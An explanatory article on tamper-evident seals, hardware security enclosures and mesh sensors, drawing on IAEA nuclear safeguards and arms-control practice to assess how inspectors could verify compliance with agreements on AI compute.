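# Tamper-Evident Seals, Enclosures and Mesh Sensors: From Arms Control to AI Data Centers

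## What seals and tamper-protected enclosures can promise

Tamper protection consists of physical measures that reveal, hinder or respond to attempts to open or alter equipment. Nuclear inspectors rely on it when they seal a container and return months later to see whether anyone has opened it. Banks use it to protect the boxes that hold their cryptographic keys. More recently, AI governance researchers have proposed it for the processors that train and run large AI models, so that a regulator or treaty partner could check how the owner uses them.

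Suppose an inspector installs a server of AI processors in a data center, fixes a numbered seal across the lid and leaves. The company that operates the server owns the building, controls the power, cooling, cameras and guards, and will have the server to itself for six months. A circuit in the server counts how much computation the company performs, an agreement caps that count, and the company may want to exceed the cap.

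Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take their names for the two sides from computer security. The operator is the prover, which claims to comply and wants others to believe it. The inspector works for the verifier, which checks the claim. A prover can be a company or a government, and a verifier can be a government body or a third party. In their scheme, the verifier only finds violations, and penalizing them is a separate step.

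### Four promises on one server

The commercial product most similar to the sealed server is the hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated device that stores and uses cryptographic keys inside a protected enclosure. Entrust's *Glossary* for its nShield HSMs defines tamper evidence, resistance, detection and response separately. Each corresponds to something the inspector could add to her server.

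The seal gives tamper evidence, which Entrust defines as a material or mechanism that indicates, under visual inspection, that tampering has occurred. A seal therefore reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. If the operator opens the lid in the second week and the next inspection is in the sixth month, the inspector doesn't find out until then. She must also be able to see the change. *Physical Security*, Entrust's guide to the same product line, describes a small module, the nShield Edge, whose core sits in a block of epoxy. An attack on the epoxy would leave marks, but a sealed outer case hides the epoxy from view, so Entrust counts it as tamper resistance but not as tamper evidence.

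A hardened case provides tamper resistance, which means an attacker needs special tools and more time to open it. But this operator has plenty of time. A case that takes a skilled team a week to open would stop a burglar with one night, but it would only delay an operator with six months. Resistance on its own also gives the inspector no information, so it helps her mainly when the extra work leaves marks she can later find.

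A mesh detects tampering while it is happening. It is a dense pattern of fine conductors around the protected volume, and a circuit continuously measures its electrical properties, which change if the mesh is cut or pierced. The definition in *Tamper Detection*, from the chip maker Microchip, covers only this sensing and not any response by the device. An alarm alone would be of little use to the inspector, because it would have to leave the building over the operator's network, where the operator could block it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a monitoring processor and a secure enclosure for AI hardware. They suggest that each accelerator (a processor board built for AI computation) frequently send an "all OK" message, and that somebody investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

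Sensors cause false alarms. Entrust's nShield Solo XC treats abnormal temperature or voltage, a low battery and a failed sensor as tamper events. If nobody can find the cause, Entrust wants the customer to treat the module as compromised and have it destroyed. The same rule would be expensive for a server with several AI chips. Baker and colleagues assume a price of $30,000 for each Nvidia H100, which is now an older model.

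Tamper response is an automatic reaction to detected tampering, such as a circuit that erases the keys when the mesh breaks. This erasure, called zeroization, needs power and a working controller. If the battery in Entrust's Solo XC fails, the module cannot erase its secrets until mains power returns, and if the controller never starts, they are not erased at all. Entrust's remedy is to check for a confirmation signal, a light that blinks in Morse code, and to physically destroy any module that does not give it. In the inspector's server, the operator would be the one checking for that signal.

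Erasing keys also doesn't stop a processor from computing. A server that has lost its signing key can no longer authenticate itself, but its chips may still train a model. Petrie and Aarne therefore want tampering to disable the accelerator permanently where the promise concerns how it will be used in the future. Where the verifier only needs to learn of large-scale cheating afterwards, they think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough.

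Neither vendors nor governance researchers keep to these meanings. Entrust itself lists "tamper detection" among the features of its signed audit logs, presumably meaning that a later reader can notice an edited record. By the company's own definitions, that is closer to evidence. Thales' *Tamper Protection*, the equivalent page from another HSM maker, describes a strong enclosure that provides tamper evidence and adds that an attempt to tamper would probably destroy the circuitry. The passage mentions no sensor that triggers the destruction, so the damage appears to come from the attacker's clumsiness rather than from a tamper response, and a buyer should not rely on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) groups seals, video surveillance and possibly remote attestation under tamper-evident chips. Attestation is a device's signed statement about its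 identity and the software it runs, and it does not show whether anyone has opened the enclosure.

The vocabulary is a smaller problem than the fact that an HSM is designed to protect its owner against other people. Entrust therefore lets the owner of its rack-mounted model, the nShield Connect, switch off tamper detection from a menu. The company advises against this, and doing so resets the unit, so the owner needs a set of administrator cards to restore the keys. Thales makes the owner responsible for ensuring that no attacker ever gets unsupervised access to both the HSM and its passwords. Both arrangements make sense for a bank, but an inspector has to treat the owner as the suspect, and the owner has unsupervised access from the start. An HSM's good record in banking therefore only partly applies to inspections.

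### Why "tamper-proof" needs an attacker

NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes an HSM as "tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant", not "tamper-proof". Entrust's glossary has no entry for "tamper-proof". Thales concedes that an attacker with unlimited resources, a stolen appliance and a well-equipped engineering laboratory might breach the physical security, but maintains that the attacker could not decipher the extracted data without the password or key.

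This caution is needed because resistance is defined by the time, skill and equipment an attack takes, which depend on the attacker as well as the device. The same enclosure can hold for years against a technician with hand tools and for a few days against a laboratory that owns a focused ion beam, a machine for cutting and rewiring chips under a microscope. A claim of resistance must therefore specify the attacker to be testable.

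AI governance papers use the word "tamper-proof" more freely. Baker and colleagues list "tamper-proof server enclosures" among the things that engineers still have to design, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* names tamper-proof enclosures as a key difficulty. The word does little harm as a label for an unsolved problem, but it would be useless in a specification because no laboratory could determine whether a given enclosure passed.

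Nobody outside the industry can say with much confidence how good the best existing enclosures are. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, at the top level of FIPS 140, the US certification scheme for cryptographic modules. They knew of no public break of any of them, but this is weak evidence of security, because the makers publish little about their defenses and an intelligence service that broke one would keep quiet. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever researchers had obtained a hardware security module (HSM), they had broken its security guarantees. That claim comes from a single anonymous interview, and the example that follows it in the paper is a timing attack on a security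 chip, run from a laptop, which no enclosure would have stopped.

Petrie and Aarne propose a more modest standard, under which the drawbacks of circumvention should outweigh the benefits for most actors in most circumstances. This seems right, but their precedent is badly chosen. They credit the Biological Weapons Convention with making violations less worthwhile through impromptu inspections, whereas Baker and colleagues say that the treaty lacks formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. The standard also requires someone to quantify both the drawbacks and the benefits, and nobody has done so for AI hardware.

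### What the enclosure has to protect

The inspector could draw her tamper boundary, the surface inside which she trusts the hardware, around a chip, a circuit board, a server, a rack or a whole hall. The AI chip is a piece of silicon that does arithmetic in bulk, and stacks of fast memory beside it hold the model while it runs. Chip, memory and supporting parts sit on a circuit board called the accelerator. A server is a metal tray that holds one or more of these boards, an ordinary processor to direct them and network cards to reach other machines. Trays slide into a rack, a cabinet about the height of a person, and rows of racks fill a hall, with power and cooling around them. In Nvidia's NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack from the company's Blackwell generation, each compute tray holds two boards with two AI chips apiece. The whole rack holds 72 chips, and separate switch trays connect every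 chip to every other. Each chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

Governed hardware, meaning hardware with built-in means to prove or enforce compliance with a rule, contains things that an ordinary server does not, including a signing key and a monitoring circuit. The key is a secret number used to sign each report to the verifier, and anyone who copies it can sign false reports on any computer. An attacker who can reset the monitoring circuit's counter does not need to remove anything from the box. The wires that feed the circuit matter as much as the circuit itself. Petrie and Aarne warn that a monitoring module placed away from the main data path may receive readings that an attacker can fake.

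Some proposals also limit how the chips can be used. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, chips throttle their own performance unless the verifier periodically sends a signed confirmation that they are in compliance. Enclosures can also protect model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. RAND, the US research institute, warns that a thief who obtains them gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The weights usually belong to the prover, so here the enclosure protects the operator against outside thieves, disloyal employees and possibly the verifier's own inspectors. Nuclear sites keep inspectors under constant escort for similar reasons.

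These assets can fail through theft of a secret or alteration of a device, and late discovery is of some use against alteration but very little use against theft. A verifier who finds a broken seal in month six can cancel a signing key but cannot undo the copying of model weights. The thief needs access to only one server, which may go on working exactly as before. An altered device benefits its owner only while it stays in service and appears unaltered, and one server with a false counter adds little to a large training run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that getting around usage limits might require modifying thousands or even millions of accelerators. The two failures can also overlap, since an attacker who extracts the signing key can use it to hide an alteration.

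Petrie and Aarne list six ways around a hardware guarantee: firmware bugs, badly specified rules, physical tampering, backdoors added during design or manufacturing, secret rewiring between clusters, and theft of the keys that authorize devices. An enclosure addresses physical tampering and, if it also covers the cables, some of the rewiring, but the other methods leave the seal intact.

### Three attackers

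Anyone making a claim about an enclosure's security has to specify the type of attacker, and three types are enough to judge most designs. They differ in their money, their skill and whether the law allows them to keep the hardware.

The commercial cheat is the company in the opening case. It has the server, the building and ordinary engineering talent, and it wants to break a domestic rule without anyone noticing. Petrie and Aarne expect fear of whistleblowers to limit such a scheme to a few trusted employees. Where inspections are random, they also expect the company to limit itself to tampering that is hard to spot, or to a few devices it could plausibly report as lost. The scheme may involve more people than they expect, since their own example, Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests, involved dozens of employees.

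The organized group is a well-funded criminal or commercial spying operation, most likely to target the model weights. It can hire specialists and buy equipment but has no right to be in the building, so it relies on a burglary, a bribed technician or a diverted shipment, and usually has little time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote with RAND, gives a finer scale of attackers, from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* keeps five such levels but applies them to the ideas behind the models. Both scales rank attackers by the operations they can mount, but a poorly funded attacker with six months of lawful possession may be more dangerous to an enclosure than a well-funded one with a single night.

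The state has its own laboratory and lawful possession of the hardware, and it can practice on spare units until its tampering leaves no trace. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists working on such a covert operation. The state may also have helped design or manufacture the enclosure, and could have left in a subtle weakness, such as vulnerability to a particular kind of laser attack. Petrie and Aarne concede that such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out.

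The protection seals offer depends largely on whether the state still wants to look compliant. If it does, it has to restore every seal it breaks on enough servers to matter and keep all those specialists silent, while inspectors pick servers at random. A state that has decided to break the treaty openly has no need to hide broken seals. It can put thousands of experts to work on the hardware in its halls, with only tamper resistance and tamper response to hinder them. Petrie and Aarne leave open whether anyone can build an enclosure that would withstand this, and suggest that governments with access to classified work on hardware security may be better placed to judge.

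## Deciding whether it is enough to discover tampering later

A state can probably open any one server, reset its counter and restore the seal without the inspector noticing. The inspector's scheme may still work, because cheating on a large training run requires altering many servers, and she could pick any of them for a close look. The state will struggle to open that many without someone finding at least one, and governance designs that settle for tamper evidence rely on this difficulty.

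The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, took this position early. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) presents tamper-evident chips as a fairly feasible next step, and as sufficient where somebody can occasionally inspect the hardware in person. Later generations of chips would be harder to open, so inspections would be less necessary. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

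Most proposals include inspections anyway. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI chips under international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and only four include on-chip verification mechanisms. A tamper-evident enclosure is also easier to build than one that responds to tampering. Petrie and Aarne point out that an enclosure that only has to show tampering probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

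Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, goes further and makes tamper evidence the standard against states. He takes as his model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. If a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can later find. Against companies and criminal groups, he asks only that cheating cost more than complying.

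Ansari accepts that a state laboratory can rewire or probe individual chips, but he considers it "economically implausible" to do this thousands of times. He gives no cost per chip, and cost alone looks like a weak barrier. If altering a chip cost $30,000, roughly the price of an H100, a thousand altered chips would cost $30 million, which many states could afford. The risk of discovery is probably the better deterrent, because each altered chip is one more that an inspector might pick.

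### Verification and enforcement

Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for only some of what an agreement might demand. *Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) separates verification from enforcement. Under verification alone, owners can run whatever they like on their chips, but governments can require them to prove what they ran. The threat of punishment outside the device keeps owners honest. Under enforcement, the device itself blocks forbidden uses, either by applying fixed rules to everyone or by letting some authority restrict particular owners.

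A seal suits verification because it protects a record. An intact seal gives the inspector some reason to trust the counter behind it, and a broken one shows her which record to doubt. A seal is much less useful for enforcement, because an owner who removes a usage limit can use the chip freely from that moment, and discovering the removal later doesn't restore the limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) accordingly lists anti-tamper techniques that are robust, potentially even against states, as essential for chips that run only with a license.

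"Enforcement" can also mean the penalties that follow a discovery. Finding a broken seal achieves little if nobody will impose them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but warns that they need to be paired with enforcement because they don't prevent tampering. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise says its methods can detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own.

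*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues instead that verification should ideally prevent violations. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors in a data center would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. This is true of an ordinary server, but the counter in a governed server provides such a trace, and the inspector checks whether anyone has interfered with it. The paper also argues that AI capabilities may jump unpredictably, so monitoring has to happen in real time, which a seal cannot do.

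### How many devices to inspect

The argument from numbers can be made exact. Let $f$ be the share of devices that the operator has altered, $d$ the chance that an inspection of an altered device notices the alteration, and $n$ the number of devices inspected. The chance that a randomly picked device is an altered one is $f$, so a single inspection finds tampering with probability $fd$ and finds nothing with probability $1-fd$. If the inspections are independent, all $n$ of them find nothing with probability $(1-fd)^n$. The chance that at least one finds tampering is therefore

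$$P = 1-(1-fd)^n$$

Here are some results for an operator with 10,000 devices and a verifier who inspects 500 of them.

| Altered devices | Chance that an inspection notices ($d$) | Chance of at least one discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | about 92% |
| 100 | 5% | about 22% |
| 1 | 50% | about 2.5% |
| 2,048 | 5% | about 99% |

With 100 altered devices ($f$ = 1%), the inspectors will very likely catch the operator if they notice half the alterations they examine, but will probably fail if they notice only one in twenty. A single altered device almost always escapes detection. The last row assumes 2,048 altered devices, the number of chips the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, according to Petrie and Aarne. Inspectors would almost certainly catch an operator who had to alter that many, even if they noticed only one in twenty of the alterations they examined.

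The formula allows the inspector to pick the same device twice, which she wouldn't do in practice. Correcting for this raises the 92% by less than half a percentage point. The IAEA also works with an approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that an exact method changes the number of items to inspect by at most three in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards.

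For a given number of inspections, the chance of detection depends only on the product of $f$ and $d$. An operator who becomes ten times better at hiding alterations can therefore make ten times as many at the same risk of being caught. To restore a 92% chance of detection against 100 well-hidden alterations, the verifier would need 5,000 inspections instead of 500. Better seals and inspection tools may therefore improve the odds more cheaply than more visits.

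The verifier also doesn't know $f$ or $d$, because the operator chooses how many devices to alter and how carefully. *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021) explains that IAEA experts deal with this by calculating the detection probability for a range of scenarios, from a few items with gross defects to many items with slight ones, and reporting the lowest result. They include only scenarios with enough defective items to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. AI governance has no agreed equivalent, but the number of chips needed for a prohibited training run would be a natural choice.

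Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied this kind of sampling to AI chips and estimated the staff it would take. In his scheme, each chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the model it is training, and inspectors need to reach only one chip that holds an incriminating log or shows signs of tampering. He assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and wanted a 90% chance of catching any training run of about $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end. This would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips a year each, somewhat fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

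That estimate is optimistic about seals because it assumes inspectors never overlook tampering. Shavit's formula does allow for the chance that a chip has not yet logged anything, which is about 5% over a month in his example. He expects most hardware attacks to cause damage that would be nearly impossible to hide, especially with tamper-evident packaging. But if inspectors noticed only 5% of the altered chips they examined, they would need to examine about 4,400 chips by the same arithmetic.

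### What random and independent inspections require

The formula assumes that the operator can neither predict nor influence which devices the inspector picks. The inspector therefore needs a complete list of devices to draw from, and Aarne and Petrie propose a registry that records who owns each chip and, ideally, where it is. The operator could still report altered devices as lost or broken. The verifier could count a missing device as a failed inspection, and Aarne and Petrie want broken devices to be sent to a trusted facility and destroyed.

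Sampling listed devices cannot find unlisted ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a serious weakness of this kind in nuclear verification. An early IAEA system focused on facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections. The stronger system that followed has no known major failure, although Baker counts only a few known attempts at serious violations across all the strongest nuclear verification systems.

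Independence is harder to achieve, because the devices would probably all carry the same kind of seal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the operator has found a way to reopen that seal without leaving a trace. If so, $d$ is zero for every device. In the example with 100 altered devices, this possibility lowers the overall chance of discovery from 92% to about 73%, and no number of inspections can raise it above 80%. Using two different kinds of seal on each device would help, provided they don't share the flaw.

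A flaw can also enter before anyone applies the seals. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture would affect an entire production run. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one. (Their footnote mistakenly calls this the probability that none is sampled.) The calculation also assumes that the tests recognize every backdoor in the sample, which is doubtful if a state designed the backdoor to be hard to find.

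### When later is too late

Sampling does little against the theft of model weights, because tampering with one device can be enough to steal them and discovering it later does not undo the copying. Even if the inspector examined all 10,000 devices and noticed half of all alterations, she would have only a 50% chance of finding the one altered device. Aarne and Petrie add that some forbidden ways of fine-tuning or deploying a model need only a few compromised chips, although larger violations need more.

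A stolen signing key is just as bad if all devices share it, because the thief can then forge reports for the entire fleet. Giving each device its own key mostly solves this, because the attacker must again open many enclosures, extracting a separate key for each device whose reports they want to forge. Baker and colleagues also list key revocation among the remedies for hardware that turns out to be vulnerable.

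Some shared secrets are less obvious than a signing key. Petrie and Aarne consider a design in which tampering destroys the key that unlocks a chip's firmware, the low-level code the chip needs to run. An attacker who obtained that firmware once, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, could use it to revive every chip.

Even large-scale cheating can achieve its aim before the next inspection. DeepSeek's run took 56 days, so three such runs would fit between half-yearly visits. With more frequent visits, the verifier can discover tampering sooner. If she spreads her 500 inspections evenly over the six months, and the 100 altered devices stay in service throughout, her overall chance of discovery remains 92%, but she has about a 57% chance of finding an altered device before a two-month run ends. A single visit in the sixth month would give her no chance of finding one that early.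 Somebody must still be able to act on the discovery in time to stop the run.

Other monitoring can cover the time between visits. Aarne and Petrie propose tamper-resistant cameras installed by a trusted party, and device logs that record every loss of power, so the operator has to explain the gaps. They also expect national intelligence agencies to look for secret projects. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates on-site inspections as invasive, but remote video as relatively invasive only during setup. A camera and a seal are unlikely to share a flaw, so the camera offers some protection if the operator has learned to defeat the seal. The camera would have to show the servers without revealing what they compute.

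The operator may refuse to let the inspector in. Shavit would treat a refusal as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit. This works against what he calls a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply, but not against a state that has decided to break the agreement openly. Ansari acknowledges that the IAEA, too, depends on the consent of the states it inspects.

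Finally, the inspector may find a mark that does not prove tampering. Suppose that heat and careless handling have damaged 1% of all seals. If she inspected 500 devices belonging to an honest operator, she would find about five doubtful seals on average, and the chance of finding at least one would exceed 99%. With 100 altered devices and a $d$ of 50%, she would find only two or three real alterations on average. The 92% is therefore the chance of finding at least one real alteration, and she must still distinguish it from ordinary wear before she can accuse anyone.

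Closer examination could settle some of these cases. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of hardware by methods such as delayering, which removes a chip's layers one at a time so that specialists can compare its circuits with the approved design. The same methods could be used on a suspicious device, though delayering would destroy the chip. The parties would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as proof and who pays for a chip that turns out not to have been tampered with.

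### Choosing between evidence and response

A person specifying protection for AI hardware can work through these questions in order:

1. Could one compromised device cause the harm? If it holds model weights that must stay secret, the enclosure needs a tamper response that erases the secrets or the keys that decrypt them. If it holds a key that all devices share, give each device its own key and ask again.
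2. Does the promise have to hold after the owner stops cooperating? A report on how much computation a company performed last quarter can rely on tamper evidence. A limit that has to survive a state's withdrawal from a treaty needs a response that disables the chip.
3. Will inspectors have access for as long as the promise lasts? If chips go to a country that admits no inspectors, nobody will read the seals, and tamper evidence is not enough.
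4. Can the verifier discover cheating and act on it before the harm is done? If not, try more frequent visits or cameras. If those are still too slow, the design needs a response.
5. Is the chance of discovery high enough? Calculate it for the smallest number of altered devices that would matter, with a pessimistic $d$ and an allowance for a flaw common to all seals. If the result is too low, improve the seals, inspect more devices or add a different kind of monitoring.

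Checking past training runs on a large, declared fleet is the clearest case for tamper evidence, provided that inspectors can visit often and each device has its own key.

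## Applying and checking seals in nuclear safeguards and arms control

The IAEA has sealed nuclear material since the 1960s, and its procedures are the closest working model for an inspector who leaves a seal on a server and returns six months later. In 2023 it verified 26,000 seals on nuclear material, critical plant equipment and its own instruments, similar to the 23,600 it reported for 2020 and the 25,600 for 2022.

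These seals give tamper evidence but no physical protection. The IAEA's 2011 manual *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* defines a sealing system as the container, the wire or other link that closes it, and the seal itself. The inspector has to examine all three, because someone could cut through the back of the container and weld it shut again without disturbing the seal.

### The life of a metal cap

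The traditional IAEA seal is a copper and brass cap no larger than a coin. Each cap has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which the IAEA records before issuing the cap to an inspector. The markings are random scratches and smears of solder, so even the manufacturer could not easily duplicate them.

IAEA's *Small device big effect* (2022) describes the next steps. The inspector runs a multistrand wire around the item, threads it between the base and the cap, and snaps the cap on. The markings are now inside, where the operator can't see them. When she returns, perhaps years later, she looks for damage to the wire and the container. She then cuts the wire and takes all the parts back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the inner markings with the earlier images.

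The cap is cheap and quick to fit, which matters when the inspector is working near radioactive material. But she leaves the site without knowing whether the seal was tampered with, and the comparison in Vienna takes a lot of labor. In 2011 the agency was already planning to read the metal surface with a laser and to test the wire with an electrical probe.

The procedure also relies on the honesty of the people who handle the seals. Anyone with access to unused caps or reference images could help an operator cheat, and an inspector could report a check she never made. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, criticized the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its inspectors and the staff who process their data. That criticism may no longer hold, but a new AI inspectorate would also have to decide how to vet its staff.

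The designated successor is the field verifiable passive seal, made of aluminum and polycarbonate, with patterns etched into its parts. It can be fitted without tools and has no battery or electronics. When the IAEA demonstrated it in 2022, the main attraction was a handheld reader that lets the inspector check the seal on site against reference photographs. The reader also logs who attached and checked each seal, where and when. Staff previously tracked this by hand. The agency planned to use the seal more widely from 2023 and intends it to replace all the copper and brass ones eventually. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, write that the old cap was hard to replace partly because it had become ingrained in safeguards culture over more than 50 years.

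### Fiber loops, bolts and electronic seals

Some older seals can already be checked on site. The COBRA seal replaces the wire with a loop of many thin plastic fibers. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibers at random, so light shone into the ends of the loop produces an unpredictable pattern. The inspector photographs this pattern right after fitting the seal and again when she returns. A later version, COBRA V, also has reflective metal particles molded into its body, which appear in the same photograph.

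The agency's underwater seals are bolts that an inspector reads with ultrasound. Each bolt contains a random arrangement of metal discs that identifies it, and a separate pin that breaks when someone tries to remove the bolt. The inspector can therefore identify the original bolt even after it has broken. This is useful because a genuine seal may have broken by accident, whereas an intact seal with the wrong identity was almost certainly put there deliberately.

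The electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) replaced an electronic seal from the late 1970s whose manufacturer had stopped supporting it. EOSS sends a pulse of light around a fiber loop about eight times a second and records the time, date and duration of every opening. The loop can be more than a kilometer long. The seal can be reused after an authorized opening, and the agency can read it remotely.

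An electronic seal has to protect its own records, so EOSS also uses tamper response. Switches monitor the housing, and a foil of fine wires lines the inside to detect drilling. If either detects an intrusion, the seal deletes the keys it uses to authenticate its data. An emergency battery with a life of about ten years powers the deletion, while the main batteries last two years. The 2011 manual describes tampering with the fiber as "extremely difficult". However, Johnston and his team at Los Alamos, who reported defeating every seal they studied, found that electronic seals in general were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones.

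Adhesive seals have the narrowest use, because the IAEA allows them only for temporary applications of 24 hours or less. Keeping a tamper-evident sticker on a server for six months would far exceed that limit.

### When a seal is broken or the result is unclear

A damaged seal does not by itself prove a violation. The IAEA raises anomalies and inconsistencies with the state concerned, follows up as needed, and must address them before drawing its yearly conclusion about that state. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the state must also report without delay any unexpected change to a container or building that would make unauthorized removal of nuclear material possible. An operator who accidentally breaks a seal therefore has a good reason to report it before the inspector finds it.

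The seal is meant to preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. They measure the material once, and the seal lets them rely on that measurement. If the seal breaks, they can measure again by counting and weighing the items, using radiation detectors, or sending samples to a laboratory. This takes time and exposes them to some radiation, but it restores most of the knowledge they lost.

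Cameras fail in similar ways. During the expansion of a Finnish spent-fuel store, a crane parked near a temporary wall blocked the surveillance system's view. According to the IAEA, inspectors had to establish by other means that nobody had changed the routes by which fuel could leave. They checked the store's dimensions against the design information. When the work was finished, they walked through the building to check for new openings and reassessed all the camera views.

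A broken seal is harder to recover from on a server than on stored plutonium, because an inspector can weigh the plutonium again but cannot re-measure last month's computation. If someone may have had access to the server's counter, reading it again does not resolve the doubt. The inspector can examine the hardware for alterations to judge whether to trust future readings, but to check past ones she needs a second record that the same intrusion could not have changed. An AI agreement should therefore specify that record before any seals are applied.

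### Why seals need cameras and accounts

Where material is hard to reach and remeasure, the IAEA often covers a credible route for removing it with two devices that work independently and don't fail in the same way. These can be two types of seal, a seal and a camera, or two kinds of camera. This guards against a flaw common to all seals of one type.

Unlike a seal, a camera also provides some evidence of what happened while the container was open. The IAEA sets the interval between pictures so that any movement of an item appears in at least two of them, which shows the direction of travel. The camera also needs protection, so the agency houses its current model in a tamper-indicating container and encloses the sensor, critical electronics and cryptographic secrets in a further protected core.

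Both devices support material accounting, which the IAEA compares to a bank audit. The inspector checks the plant's records against the state's reports, then checks that the material is there. She gets a list of items and a map of their locations. The list can have several levels, such as boxes, the fuel bundles in each box and the rods in each bundle, and she can ask for the contents of any box. A seal on an unlisted container, or a listed container with no seal, would itself be an anomaly.

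Accounts also let inspectors visit at short notice without stopping the plant. At some fuel factories, the operator declares its shipments and receipts through a secure electronic mailbox, normally every day, and keeps the items on site for an agreed period, usually one to three working days. Inspectors visit on random dates with less than 48 hours' notice, so the operator has to commit to its declaration before it knows whether anyone will check it.

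Remote reading reduces the number of visits but doesn't replace them. The IAEA monitored 165 facilities remotely in 2023. An inspector still has to return to check a passive seal, and a state or a war can prevent that. The IAEA (2026) told its board that it had stopped all in-field verification in Iran in February 2026. Until inspectors return, they cannot check any passive seals that remain there.

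### Missiles and warheads

Arms-control inspectors face a more suspicious host, and the objects they count may be secret. One solution is to monitor what leaves a facility. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Under it, each side stationed inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, so the Americans needed to know which one was inside each closed canister that left the plant. They measured what came out through the gate and later used an X-ray machine to image part of the canister.

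The START treaty of 1991 continued this portal monitoring at Votkinsk and added a US plant at Promontory, Utah. New START, signed in 2010, dropped the resident inspectors and relied on visits, notifications and a unique identifier on every missile.

Portal monitoring works for missiles because they are too big to leave a site any other way. An AI accelerator fits in a suitcase, so a guard at a data center's loading dock would need to search people as well as trucks.

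Inspectors who count a mobile missile at one base in May and one at another base in June need an identifier to tell whether they have seen the same missile twice. A painted serial number is easy to copy, so during the START years US laboratories developed reflective particle tags, which are clear coatings full of tiny crystals that reflect light in a pattern too complicated to reproduce. COBRA V uses the same idea. Such a tag identifies an object but doesn't show whether anyone has opened it, so a warhead container would need a seal as well.

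Warheads add a further difficulty because the host may not let inspectors touch anything. Johnston and colleagues point out that inspectors may have to watch while the facility's own staff fit or remove the seals. Most seals rest on the assumption that the person fitting them wants them to work. If that person works for the host, the inspector can't be sure that the seal she approved is the one on the container, or that it is properly closed. The remedies Johnston and colleagues list include challenge inspections and rules that let inspectors keep the used parts for examination.

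Civilian safeguards have begun to let operators handle seals because sending inspectors is expensive. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where casks will need sealing and unsealing roughly every day for decades. The IAEA already lets operators attach an EOSS seal, as long as its inspectors verify the seal before anyone removes it.

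### Equipment that both sides must trust

Suppose inspectors want to confirm that a closed container holds a warhead. A radiation detector could do this, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the design, so the host will accept only a device that shows yes or no. The host worries that the device secretly stores the measurement, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to show yes. Each side has reason to doubt a device the other supplied. Letting each side examine it in turn doesn't help much, because whoever has it last could alter it.

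One solution is for both sides to agree on a design, build several identical copies and let chance decide which to use. The "choose or keep" procedure that Johnston and colleagues recommend for seals is based on this idea. Suppose the host delivers ten devices, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigged one device, there is a one-in-ten chance that she uses it for the measurement; otherwise, she dismantles it. If the host rigged two, she is certain to dismantle at least one of them. The procedure assumes that dismantling reveals the alteration. It also assumes that nobody can reach the chosen device between the draw and the measurement, so that device needs its own seal.

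The IAEA deals with a milder version of this problem when it shares equipment with operators. At one plutonium plant it relies on a network of 142 neutron detectors that the operator owns, with added measures to authenticate the results. Its newer cameras keep all sensitive parts and data in an electronically sealed core, so other parties can replace the remaining components but cannot forge pictures. Under a data-sharing system introduced in 2009, the IAEA releases its own data for a facility only after the operator or state has submitted an encrypted declaration. Presumably this order prevents anyone from fitting the declaration to the data.

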